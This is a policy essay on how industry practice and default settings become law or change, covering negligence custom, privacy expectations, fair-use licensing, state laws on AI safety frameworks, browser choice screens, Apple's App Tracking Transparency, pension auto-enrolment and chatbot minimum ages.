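The slow pace of the search dispute would also matter more for chatbots. Regulators first questioned Google's policy in 2007 and were still asking for changes in 2010. If Anthropic's figure of 18 to 24 months to develop a model is typical, a chatbot developer could complete one or two generations of models in that time. A regulator who then won the argument could have the stored conversations deleted, but models already trained on them would retain what they had learned.

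## How courts and legislators turn industry practice into law

Courts do not have to follow common industry practice, though OpenAI complained that the order to keep deleted chats broke "industry norms". Such practice gains legal force only when judges use it to decide what counts as careful, private or fair, or when legislators write it into a statute.

### Negligence and the missing radios

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge this by looking at what others in the same business do. Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) is the leading American opinion on how far following industry practice can excuse a company.

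In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a sheltered anchorage in fair weather, ran into a gale off New Jersey the next day and lost one barge each. Radio forecasts had predicted stronger winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. The crews of the two tugs missed the forecasts because the privately owned radios on board did not work.

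Only one tug line on the coast supplied radios, according to the extract from the opinion in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable for lacking them. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must have the last word.

Hand found that the trade had no settled custom, so the case did not really test that famous sentence. Some tugs carried radios and others did not, which was enough for him to conclude that those who had them "were right, and the others too slack". On this reasoning, a few companies that adopt a precaution can make it harder for the rest to defend going without it.

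American courts still treat custom as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law quoted in Open Casebook, following custom suggests that a defendant was careful but does not rule out negligence. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, reached a similar conclusion about industry standards from a fairly small set of reported cases. Following a standard almost never decided a case, and breaking one rarely did so by itself. In a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash, for example, the judge let Tesla cite the engineering scale that classes its system as only Level 2, but the jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

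Doctors have traditionally had more protection, because courts judged them by what other doctors did. The law professor James Gibson argued in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (2008) that this can steadily raise the standard. Suppose most doctors order one scan for a complaint, and nervous ones order two to avoid lawsuits. Once enough doctors order two, that becomes the custom, and a nervous doctor has to order three. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, adopted a rule in 2024 that medical custom informs the standard of care but does not determine it.

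### Reasonable expectations of privacy

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, courts have mostly treated police conduct as a search if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The test doesn't restrict companies, but their products can change how much privacy people expect.

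Critics call the test circular because the law protects the privacy people expect, and those expectations depend partly on what the law and technology have already allowed. Gibson's *Rights Accretion Redux* (2020) illustrates this with three Supreme Court cases. In 1986 the Court allowed police to look into a property from a plane at 1,000 feet without a warrant, and in 1989 it allowed them to do so from a helicopter at 400 feet. In 2001 it ruled against police who had pointed a thermal camera at a house, partly because such cameras were not in "general public use". Gibson infers that the police might have won if they had waited until the cameras were popular.

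Expectations may be harder to change than this argument implies. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. In surveys taken just afterwards, people who had heard of the ruling expected slightly more privacy for their phones, but the effect had disappeared a year later. This is good evidence that a single court decision does not change public opinion for long, but much weaker evidence about defaults, because people use a product every day for years and most of them never read about a ruling.

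Donelson (2021), in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, replies that the worry extends beyond court rulings. Something improper may have lowered people's expectations of privacy, and judges may then cite those lower expectations to withhold protection. Donelson proposes that courts stop asking whether the person actually expected privacy. That would help people who no longer expect it, but judges would still have to decide what society accepts as reasonable, and a widespread practice could influence that too.

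In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court had to decide how much weight to give a company's opt-in figures. Police investigating a 2019 robbery in Virginia had got a warrant for Google's location records of phones within 150 metres of the scene. The records came from Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes once its owner had turned the service on. The government argued that users had chosen to share their locations and so could not expect privacy from the police. To show that they had a real choice, it said that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned the service on. It conceded that the case would be "much closer" if 80 per cent had.

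The majority refused to make a constitutional right depend on such a count. It asked what percentage would be enough, and whether users would lose protection if a feature became less popular. It also doubted that turning on the service was much of a choice. Google prompted people repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but did not explain in the prompt how often it would record their location.

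Industry practice still mattered in *Chatrie*, because the majority reasoned that apps had become part of ordinary life and people should not lose their privacy by using them. Widespread use of the technology therefore strengthened the privacy claim, whereas in the thermal camera case it would have weakened it. Justice Gorsuch agreed that the police had conducted a search but rejected the *Katz* test. He complained that nobody knows whether it depends on what people do expect or what they should expect.

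By the time of the ruling, Google no longer had the records that geofence warrants seek, because in July 2025 it had begun storing Location History on users' devices. Justice Alito gave this as a reason not to have taken the case, in a dissent described in NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). But many other apps still collect people's locations, and the ruling will probably apply to them.

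### How buying a licence can create the need for one

US copyright law allows some copying without permission, which it calls fair use. When judges decide whether a use is fair, an important question is whether it harms the market for the original work, including the market for licences. Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, argued that this lets cautious habits expand the law. His later essay gives illustrative odds, which work like this for a film-maker who wants to show a copyrighted photograph:

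1. In year one, nobody sells licences for this kind of use, and she has an 80 per cent chance of winning if the photographer sues. Her insurer and distributor don't want the risk, so she pays for a licence.
2. By year three, other film-makers have done the same, and selling these licences has become a regular business.
3. In year four, someone uses a photograph without paying. The photographer can now point to lost licence fees, and the film-maker's chance of winning has fallen to 20 per cent.
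4. Uses that were once completely safe now carry some risk, so people start buying licences for those too.

Copyright owners have gained rights although no legislator has changed the law and no court has ruled on this kind of use.

Gibson now thinks he overemphasised fear of risk. If a licence costs $5,000 and losing in court would cost $100,000, a 20 per cent chance of losing means an expected loss of $20,000, before lawyers' fees, so buying the licence is sensible even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Gibson admits that he tells his consulting clients to buy licences even when he is fairly confident they would win in court, knowing that this contributes to the process he criticises.

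Several scholars have replied that fair use is more predictable than Gibson claimed. One of them, Matthew Sag, found a category of cases in which the person relying on fair use had an 87 per cent chance of winning. Gibson answers that this still leaves enough risk to make people hesitate. Courts have also sometimes resisted the feedback. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that copyright owners cannot gain control of parody, news reporting and similar uses just by selling licences for them.

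In 2005 documentary film-makers published a statement of what they considered fair use, and they got insurers to accept it. The practice of buying unnecessary licences had depended on other businesses' caution, and it began to change when those businesses agreed to a different rule. Gibson had wrongly thought it nearly impossible for film-makers to agree to stop buying these licences, since they would also have to persuade their insurers and distributors.

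### From voluntary safety frameworks to state law

Legislators can turn a practice into law much faster by copying it into a statute. American states have begun to do this with safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers say which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will use if a model has them.

Anthropic published the first prominent AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The practice was voluntary but not wholly the industry's own idea, since the British and South Korean governments had organised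 the summit.

California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of these companies.

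| | What companies had volunteered | What the states require |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Most leading developers did | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027 |
| Following it | A promise the company could drop | A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined in California |
| Reporting serious incidents | No common deadline | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
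| Protecting whistleblowers | Each company had its own policy | California protects them by law |
| Outside checks | Testing on terms the company accepted | Annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Holding back a model that is too dangerous | 16 companies promised this in Seoul | California has no general duty to do so |

California copied the framework almost unchanged. A developer must explain how it sets its risk thresholds, applies safeguards and protects its models from theft, but it still chooses the thresholds. The deadlines, whistleblower protections and fines were mostly new. The most important omission is the promise to hold back a dangerous model, which California requires a developer to keep only if the developer's own framework includes it.

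Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons, then releases a model in March without the test. Before 2026, breaking that promise might have brought the developer some bad publicity. Now California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But if the developer had changed its framework in February to make outside testing optional, and published the new version with its reasons for the change, skipping the test in March would probably have been legal.

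Companies revise these documents. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. California's law would require a company to disclose such a change but would not prevent it.

### Is it wise to enact what companies already do?

Writing an existing practice into law is quick. California's law took effect a little over two years after Anthropic published the first framework. The state's DMV took longer than that to decide its case over Tesla's product names. Legislators also knew the rule was workable, because several companies were already doing most of what it required.

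In 2024 California's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual audits and forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed SB 53 a year later. He had objected to the earlier bill's design, so the veto does not prove that only existing practice could have become law, but asking for less did get California a law much sooner.

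Writing a practice into law can also stop companies from abandoning it under pressure from rivals, which is useful when the practice is good. For example, a law limiting retention of search logs to 90 days would have stopped Yahoo from lengthening its retention period in 2011 to bring it closer to its competitors'. SB 53 mainly ensures that developers keep a framework, since they can still weaken it.

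The main objection is that the regulated companies have largely chosen their own minimum standards. Legislators who start from existing documents may never ask what a safe developer would do, and once a law passes, they may feel they have dealt with the problem. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

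Making promises enforceable may even weaken them, since it gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its framework vague. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can also discourage developers from investigating new risks, because what they write down may become evidence against them. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers are investigating properly. Illinois's audits come closer to this than anything in California's law, but an auditor who only checked whether a company had followed its own framework could approve a company whose framework was very weak.

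Negligence law could raise the minimum standard of care without a new statute. Under *The T. J. Hooper*, a developer that follows its framework and does everything its rivals do can still lose if a court decides that the whole industry has lagged. If one developer adopts a costly safeguard, an injured person can cite it as evidence that the others could have done the same. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to give AI standards limited weight as proof of care, because these standards are emerging before there is much experience of accidents. Plaintiffs can also use a company's internal policies against it if it ignores them.

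But courts can only do this when someone has been harmed and sues, and the case reaches a judgment. Hurwitz and Lu note that a prominent lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death was reportedly settled in January 2026. Settlements like this may lead companies to change their products, but they leave other courts with no ruling to follow.

Illinois's audits may also make frameworks harder to repeal. Firms that check developers every year will earn money from the requirement, much as suppliers of consent banners do from European cookie law. These auditors would have a reason to defend the audits if AI companies tried to get rid of them, and to resist a better system that did not need auditors.

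## Which interventions changed a settled default

State laws on AI safety frameworks are too new to judge, but older attempts to change a default can be compared. An attempt can succeed at three levels: it can change the default, change how people behave, and reduce the harm that prompted it. Tesla changed a default when it dropped the name Autopilot, for example, but the effect on drivers and crashes is unknown.

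Companies and regulators often claim success once a default setting has changed, because anyone can check that by looking at a screen or a web page. Changes in behaviour are harder to check because measuring them takes usage records, which companies rarely share. It is also harder to show that the new setting reduced harm, since a fall in harm may have several causes.

### Choice screens for browsers

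Since 7 March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest technology companies, has required Apple and Google to show phone users a choice screen. Users pick a browser from a list instead of keeping Safari or Chrome by default.

Akesson and colleagues measured how the EU's browser choice screens affected Firefox use. They compared weekly figures on Firefox's daily users in the 27 EU countries with those in 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025, and attributed any additional rise in the EU to the choice screens. On Apple's iOS, Firefox use was about 12 per cent higher in the first month than it would have been without the law, and 113 per cent higher from 15 months on. On Android, there was no measurable effect at first, and the long-run increase was 12 per cent.

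Apple and Google applied the same law differently. Apple showed the browser choice screen to existing users when they opened Safari after a software update. Google showed it mainly to people setting up a new or reset phone, and only if Chrome was the default. Even when these people chose another browser, Chrome usually kept its place in the row of icons at the bottom of the home screen.

In December 2024, an Apple update showed the browser choice screen again to users who still had Safari as their default and removed the "Not Now" button. Firefox's gain on iOS was about 59 per cent in the month of that update and 98 per cent three months later. The timing suggests that showing the screen again helped, but Apple changed several features at once, so the study cannot show which change mattered.

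A rough calculation shows how much Google's approach may have limited the effect on Android. In a survey of five European countries, 36 per cent of smartphone users planned to buy a new phone within a year. If only those people saw the screen, a 12 per cent rise across all users means a rise of about 33 per cent among those who saw it (12 ÷ 0.36). Samsung makes about half the Android phones in use in the EU, and some of its models don't have Chrome as the default. If no Samsung phone showed the screen, the rise among those who saw it would be about 68 per cent. Both figures may be too high, because more people will have bought a phone in 15 months than in 12.

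Mozilla supplied the data for this research, employs two of the seven authors and had funded an earlier project by four of the others. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* nevertheless attributes the results to "independent researchers". The large difference between iOS and Android is hard to explain by bias alone, since the same people analysed both in the same way. But the researchers had data only on Firefox, so they could not tell which browsers its new users had left or whether other small browsers gained too. Their estimate of the choice screens' effect also includes the effect of anything else that changed for Firefox in the EU, but not elsewhere, at the same time.

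### Why a doubling can leave the market almost unchanged

Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, judged the same law much less favourably. He used data from StatCounter, a company that counts page views on more than 1.5 million websites, to compare EU countries with other rich ones. He estimated that the law cut Chrome's market share by 1.8 percentage points and Google's share of searches by 0.56 points. Firefox gained less than half a point. He estimated that an earlier choice screen, which the EU had made Microsoft show Windows users from 2010, reduced Internet Explorer's share by about two points.

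Both studies can be right about Firefox. A browser with 0.4 per cent of the market that grows by 113 per cent still has only 0.85 per cent, which is a large gain for that browser but has very little effect on the market leader. Vasquez Duque's data also ended in early 2025, before much of the growth on iOS. His estimate for Chrome is harder to interpret, because Chrome lost more than Firefox and Opera together gained, and he found no clear change for other browsers.

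Choice screens have had even less effect on which search engine people use. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025) compared three attempts to reduce Google's dominance of search on Android phones in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*. Google's share of searches fell by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area, which relied on a choice screen, but by more than ten points in Russia and Turkey.

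Vasquez Duque points out that Russia and Turkey did much more than ask users to choose. Russia also made Google end its exclusive agreements with phone makers, and the Russian choice screen offered only two rivals, both Russian. Turkey had no choice screen. It stopped Google from requiring or paying phone makers to install only Google's search engine, and Huawei then made the Russian search engine Yandex the default on its phones. Turkey's result therefore comes from one default replacing another. This fits the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, where changing the default moved far more people than asking them to choose.

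Users who miss the choice screen, or change their minds later, have to find the setting themselves. *Designing Better Digital Competition Remedies* (Petrie, 2025) describes a test in which 26 people in Germany tried to change their default browser. The iPhone's settings hid the option whenever Safari was already the default. Several Windows users gave up or wrongly believed they had succeeded. Petrie works for Mozilla and the test was small, but the missing iPhone option can be checked independently. The regulated companies design much of the remedy themselves, and they have little reason to make switching easy.

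The browser choice screen has changed some people's behaviour, but Chrome and Google Search remain dominant, so it has not yet done much to achieve the EU's larger aim of making these markets more competitive.

### Apple's App Tracking Transparency

In April 2021, Apple changed the default for tracking by apps on iPhones without waiting for a regulator. It had long given each device an advertising identifier, a number that companies could use to recognise the same person in different apps, much as a third-party cookie does on different websites. Apps could read the number unless the user had found a setting that blocked it. Under App Tracking Transparency (ATT), an app must ask permission before it can read the number, using a standard message with buttons to allow or refuse tracking. If the user refuses, or the app never asks, Apple withholds the number.

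Kraft, Skiera and Koschella (2023), in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, analysed billions of advertisements shown in 19 countries. In the United States, the share of Apple users' advertising traffic that companies could track fell from 73 to 18 per cent.

Published consent rates for ATT vary widely, partly because they are based on different groups of people. PPC Land (2026) reports rates of 11 to 15 per cent soon after launch and an industry average of 38 per cent in early 2026. Adjust, which sells advertising measurement to app makers, put the average at 35 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, but counted only people who had seen the tracking request. Children never see it, nor do adults who have set their phones to block all such requests. If half of an app's users see the request and 36 per cent of those agree, the app can track only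 18 per cent of its users.

Some people who refused tracking were still tracked. Kraft and colleagues cite a study of 1,759 British apps in which the share able to read the identifier fell from about 51 to 25 per cent. Many apps could still collect details of the device, which companies can combine to recognise it. Apple's rules forbid this, but Apple cannot block it as easily as it can withhold the identifier.

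### Did less tracking reduce harm?

App Tracking Transparency (ATT) is one of the few changed defaults whose effect on harm researchers have tried to measure. In *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023) tested whether it reduced fraud, since criminals can use leaked or traded personal data to impersonate people or choose victims. ATT affected iPhones but not Android phones, so they compared fraud before and after the change across US zip codes with different shares of iPhone users.

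After ATT, complaints to the US consumer finance regulator fell by 6.1 per cent for every additional 10 percentage points in an area's share of iPhone users. The fall was concentrated in complaints about problems that depend on stolen personal data, such as identity theft, while complaints about mortgages or student loans changed little. On forums where criminals trade data, discussion of Apple devices declined and prices for phone data rose, consistent with a smaller supply. Bian and colleagues estimate that ATT cut fraud losses by about $274 million a year.

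The pattern across types of complaint is good evidence, because a general drop in complaining would have reduced mortgage complaints too. The size of the effect is harder to believe. Taken literally, it implies that complaints would fall by about 27 per cent more in an area where half the phones are iPhones than in an area with none (1 − 0.939⁵). That is a lot for one message about advertising, particularly when many companies kept other ways to track people. Areas with many iPhones differ from others in income and habits, and the pandemic may have affected them differently. The researchers found no sign that the areas were already diverging before ATT, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They also found smaller effects in a broader database of consumer complaints. The estimated saving is about 2 per cent of the $12.5 billion in fraud losses that Americans reported in 2024.

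### Who paid for the change

App makers that sell advertising space lost income. Kraft and colleagues found that advertisements shown to trackable users sold for 51 per cent more than those shown to untrackable users. After ATT, the trackable share of traffic fell from 73 to 18 per cent, which they estimate cut the average price of an advertisement by 21 per cent. One of the researchers runs an advertising technology company, and the estimate depends heavily on the price gap between trackable and untrackable users. In the earlier research they review, the revenue that websites lose without tracking cookies ranges from 4 to 52 per cent.

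Small online shops may have lost more. Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, studied companies that advertised on Facebook and Instagram. People became 37 per cent less likely to click on advertisements that relied most on tracking, according to an earlier version of the paper. Companies moved some spending to Google, but those that had depended most on Meta still saw revenue fall by 8 to 40 per cent relative to those that had depended on it less. The loss to the economy was probably smaller, because some customers they failed to reach will have bought from a competitor.

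Critics had also feared that free apps would disappear. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) compared Apple's App Store with Google Play over 18 months. The number of new apps on the App Store dropped sharply just after ATT began but recovered within weeks. Developers used slightly less advertising software and slightly more payment software. The study had no data on developers' profits, so some may have stayed in business while earning less. The results still count against the prediction, also made during the 1997 dispute over cookies, that a protective default would drive out anyone who depended on advertising.

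### Apple's own interest in the rule

Apple had something to gain from ATT. According to PPC Land, Apple often takes a commission when people pay for an app or something in it, but generally receives nothing from the advertising that app makers sell. Apple also sells advertising based on data from its own services, and uses a separate message for it instead of the ATT one. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, provisionally found that Apple's separate message encouraged people to consent, while the ATT message for other companies' apps steered them towards refusing.

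France fined Apple €150 million over App Tracking Transparency in March 2025, and Italy fined it €98.6 million that December. The French regulator criticised how Apple had carried out the policy, not its aim of protecting privacy (Autorité de la concurrence, *Targeted advertising*, 2025). People had to answer several pop-ups, and small publishers suffered most because they relied on data from other companies. In September 2026 Apple was also facing a $2.7 billion lawsuit over claims that the policy was stricter on other developers than on Apple (Holt, *Apple has been sued for $2.7 billion over App Tracking Transparency rules*, 2026).

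Germany settled its case in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple has to remove the warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the message shown in Germany, and bring the wording closer to that of Apple's own message. App makers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of a sentence or two. Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make the changes, so the new message is due by about mid-December 2026. The authority's president said the aim was a free and informed decision, not more consent. If someone publishes German consent rates from before and after the change, comparing them will show how much of the refusal came from the old wording.

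The competition cases show that a company strong enough to change a default for a whole industry can also shape the change in its own favour, and that regulators may spend years correcting this. The cases do not show that ATT failed to protect users.

### Banning shared passwords

Legislators can also ban a default. For years, many makers of cameras, routers and other connected devices gave every unit of a model the same password, such as "admin", and few owners changed it. In 2016, a program called Mirai tried about 60 common username and password combinations on devices across the internet and took over hundreds of thousands of them. That October, attackers used these devices to overload a company that helps browsers find websites, which made Twitter, Netflix and other services unreachable for hours.

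Since January 2020, California has required any device that people can log in to from outside their local network to come with a unique password or make the owner create one during set-up. Britain has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024 and gives manufacturers the same two options. Companies that break the British law face fines of up to £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

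This kind of rule requires very little effort from users. Someone who never thinks about passwords still gets a unique one, printed on a label. These labels were cheap and familiar, since many router makers already used them. An inspector can check compliance by buying two units of a camera and comparing their passwords.

But the laws cover only new products, and a camera sold in 2017 may stay in use with its old password for a decade. Foreign sellers on online marketplaces are also harder to police than established brands. Nobody has isolated the effect of either law on attacks. Doing so would be difficult because criminals can use a camera in Brazil to attack a website in Britain, and because they also break into devices through software flaws.

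### The Children's Code

Britain's data protection regulator wrote the Children's Code, which sets out what the default should be for online services instead of only ruling one out. Services that under-18s are likely to use should, by default, give them high privacy settings and keep location tracking off, unless there is a compelling reason not to. Companies had until September 2021 to comply. Breaching the code is not itself illegal, but the regulator and the courts must take it into account when applying data protection law.

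In 2021 large platforms changed their default privacy settings for teenagers. In January TikTok made the accounts of all users aged 13 to 15 private by default, including existing ones. In July Instagram began to do the same for new users under 16, but only notified existing ones. In August YouTube announced that videos uploaded by 13- to 17-year-olds would be private by default. The companies made many of these changes worldwide, as they had done with the minimum age of 13.

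The dates suggest that the code contributed, but the platforms were also under pressure from American legislators and newspapers. The code's effect on behaviour is less certain. Instagram said that eight in ten young people accepted the private setting in tests of the new sign-up process, as research on defaults would predict. Most of these figures come from the companies.

The default also protects only teenagers whose age the platform knows. Many who gave a false age to meet the minimum of 13 will be listed as too old for the default. Public evidence does not show whether private accounts have reduced unwanted contact from strangers.

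### Automatic pension enrolment in Britain

A pensions law made the most thorough change of default in this group. From 1988, British employers could no longer make staff join the company scheme, and many private-sector workers had no workplace pension unless they signed up for one. Since October 2012, employers have had to enrol eligible staff, who can then opt out. The requirement applied to the largest employers first and reached the smallest by 2018.

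Participation among eligible employees rose from 55 per cent in 2012 to 88 per cent in 2021, according to government statistics. About one in ten of those enrolled opted out. The rule applied to existing staff as well as new recruits, and employers have to re-enrol most people who opted out about every three years.

Several features made the change to automatic pension enrolment easier. Contributions started at 2 per cent of qualifying earnings and rose to 8 per cent by 2019, so nobody's take-home pay fell sharply. The government set up a pension provider, Nest, that had to accept any employer. Pension companies also gained millions of customers, which gave them a reason to support the new default. With cookies, by contrast, the businesses that stood to lose from a change were organised, and hardly anyone stood to profit.

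Automatic enrolment was meant to reduce poverty in old age, but it is less clear how far it has done so. Most of the people it affected have not retired, and contributions of 8 per cent of part of their earnings may not provide a comfortable income. American evidence that workers undo some of the gain by cashing out early does not apply directly to Britain, where savers generally can't withdraw pension money before their mid-fifties. British savers can still offset the gain by borrowing more or saving less elsewhere.

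### The cases compared

The table adds these interventions to the earlier cases. The years run from when the default was established to when it changed, and some starting dates are a matter of judgement. For example, the count begins with the first iPhone in 2007 for phone browsers, and with the EU's 2009 amendment for consent banners.

| Default | Years | Instrument | Who had to act | Existing users reached? | Setting changed? | Behaviour changed? | Harm fell? |
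|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset phone browser, EU, 2024 | 17 | Choice screen | Apple and Google | Mostly on iOS, few on Android | If the user chose another | Firefox use up 113% on iOS, 12% on Android | Little sign of it |
| Tracking by iPhone apps, 2021 | 9 | Platform owner's rule | Apple, then app makers | Yes | Yes | Trackable US traffic down from 73% to 18% | Fraud probably fell |
| Shared passwords, California 2020 and UK 2024 | Decades | Ban | Device makers | No | On new devices | Little action needed | Unknown |
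| Public teen accounts, UK, 2021 | About 11 | Code of practice | Platforms | On some platforms | Yes, on several | Probably | Unknown |
| No workplace pension, UK, 2012 | 24 | Reversed default | Employers | Yes | Yes | Participation up from 55% to 88% | Too early |
| Third-party cookies in Firefox, 2019 | 25 | Browser maker's decision | Mozilla | Yes | Yes, for known trackers | Little action needed | Unknown |
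| Third-party cookies in Chrome | 18 so far | Browser maker's plan, dropped | Google | No | No | No | No |
| Banners without a reject button, France, 2021 | 12 | Fines | Websites | Yes | On some sites | Unknown | Unknown |
| Minimum age of 13, Australia, 2025 | 25 | Law with fines | Ten services | Only in part | Yes, in law | Children with accounts down from 52% to 42% | Too early |
| "Autopilot" name, California, 2026 | 11 | Threat to a licence | Tesla | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
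| Long storage of search logs, 2007 to 2011 | 9 | Advisory pressure | Three search companies | Probably | Partly, and Yahoo reversed it | Not applicable | Unknown |

Almost every intervention changed the setting for some people. The effects on behaviour are more mixed, and app tracking is the only case with a serious estimate of a fall in harm. Most of the unknown results are unknown because nobody has published a measurement, so they do not count as failures.

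### Conditions that go with success

When only a few firms control a default, it can change quickly if they want the change or have to accept it. Otherwise, the outcome is up to them. Apple, Mozilla and Tesla each changed a default by a single decision. Shortening the storage of search logs required only three companies to act, but one of them went back to 18 months. A default can also change when many firms have to act, as in Britain, where more than a million employers had to enrol their staff and most did.

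Interventions have a better record when regulators can check compliance themselves. They can check a product name, a password label or a payroll record without relying on the company's word. Search companies deleted data on their own servers, where outsiders could not check. In Australia, seeing that children still have accounts is not enough to prove a breach. Visibility is also not enough by itself, since most websites went on leaving the reject button out of their cookie banners even though anyone could see it was missing.

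The evidence is strongest for reaching existing users, because two companies' choice screens can be compared under the same law. The company that asked existing users produced a far larger change than the one that mostly waited for people to buy a new phone. British pensions and ATT also reached existing users, and both had large effects. Google's automatic deletion of search history did not reach existing users. A rule limited to new customers may still work eventually, but only as fast as people replace their devices or accounts.

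Large sanctions seem to matter most when the firm would rather keep the default. California threatened Tesla's sales, which were worth far more to the company than keeping a name. The French cookie fines preceded a change that guidance had failed to produce. European regulators had no comparable threat in the dispute over search logs. Mozilla and Apple needed no penalty because they chose the change themselves, and Apple could enforce its rule on other companies by withholding the identifier. Withholding it resembles a sanction that takes effect immediately and in every case, which no regulator in the table could impose.

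A ready substitute also makes a change of default easier to accept, but it reduces the harm only if it is itself less harmful. Device makers could print a label, and employers could use Nest. Few companies adopted Google's replacements for third-party cookies, and Google kept the cookies. But some app makers responded to ATT with other ways of recognising devices, and Tesla's substitute for Autopilot was Full Self-Driving, a name the judge had criticised more.

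### How far the comparison can be trusted

Eleven cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, so most have no example. The conditions also tend to occur together. Apple, for instance, was a single firm that could reach existing users, enforce its own rule and avoid much of the cost, and ATT alone doesn't show which of these advantages it needed.

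The cases are not a random sample either. Researchers are more likely to study a change that happened than a proposal that failed in committee, and companies are more willing to release data that make them look good, as Mozilla did. Firms and legislators may also pick defaults that are already becoming easier to change. Mozilla blocked tracking cookies after Firefox lost market share, and Tesla gave up Autopilot when it already had another product to sell. Some of these defaults might have changed without intervention, perhaps a few years later.

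The comparisons within a single case are more reliable than the pattern across the table. One compares Firefox on iOS with Firefox on Android under the same law, and another compares areas with many iPhones to areas with few. The table has no similar comparison for sanctions, because no regulator has randomly chosen which companies to threaten. The closest is France, where the same rules applied before and after the fines, but the sample of websites was small.

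## Which defaults are forming in AI products

The youngest default in that comparison was about nine years old when it changed. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, so AI chatbot settings are still young. But advertising networks first organised to defend third-party cookies when the cookies were less than three years old.

Most large chatbot developers already train on users' chats by default. Four other defaults are at different stages: the minimum age, whether a chatbot remembers past conversations, what it may do on a user's computer without asking, and how human it seems.

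### Minimum ages

OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT for children under 13 and requires parental consent for users aged 13 to 18, according to OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps* sets the minimum age for its Gemini chatbot at 18 for work accounts and at 13, or the country's own minimum where that differs, for personal and school accounts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the minimum age for Claude at 18. A policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 also lets Anthropic require some users to prove their age or identity, SQ Magazine reports.

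| Service | Minimum age | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13, with a parent's consent until 18 | Estimates age from behaviour; adults can correct a mistake with a selfie or ID |
| Gemini | 13 in many countries, younger if a parent switches it on | Relies on the Google account, which a parent supervises for younger children |
| Claude | 18 | Checks some users' age or identity |
| Character.AI, a companion app | 18 for open-ended chats since November 2025 | Estimates age, with outside checks |

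In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Google explains why it chose 13 as the minimum age. The number probably comes from COPPA, the American privacy law that also gave social media its age limit. Google allows the age to differ by country, as does the European rule on children's consent. OpenAI requires teenagers to have a parent's consent, but they can use ChatGPT without linking their account to a parent's, so the rule depends largely on their word.

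Google has lowered the minimum age for its chatbot, which it launched for adults in March 2023 and opened to teenagers that November. In April 2025 it told parents that children under 13 with supervised accounts would soon get access, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025). A parent has to switch Gemini on, and Google does not offer it to these children in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Requiring a parent's approval is closer to what Congress intended in 1998 than a ban that children evade by lying. But Common Sense Media's *Gemini Under 13*, which calls it the first major chatbot meant for this age group, found that the chatbot still shared inappropriate content. The report recommended direct supervision.

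OpenAI has kept 13 as the minimum age but changed what happens above it. Since August 2026 it has placed anyone it believes to be under 18 in a separate version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains how the check works:

1. The system looks at signals such as the topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed.
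2. If it estimates that the person is under 18, it moves the account to the teen version, even if the owner gave an adult's date of birth.
3. An adult can reverse this by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes the file within seven days.

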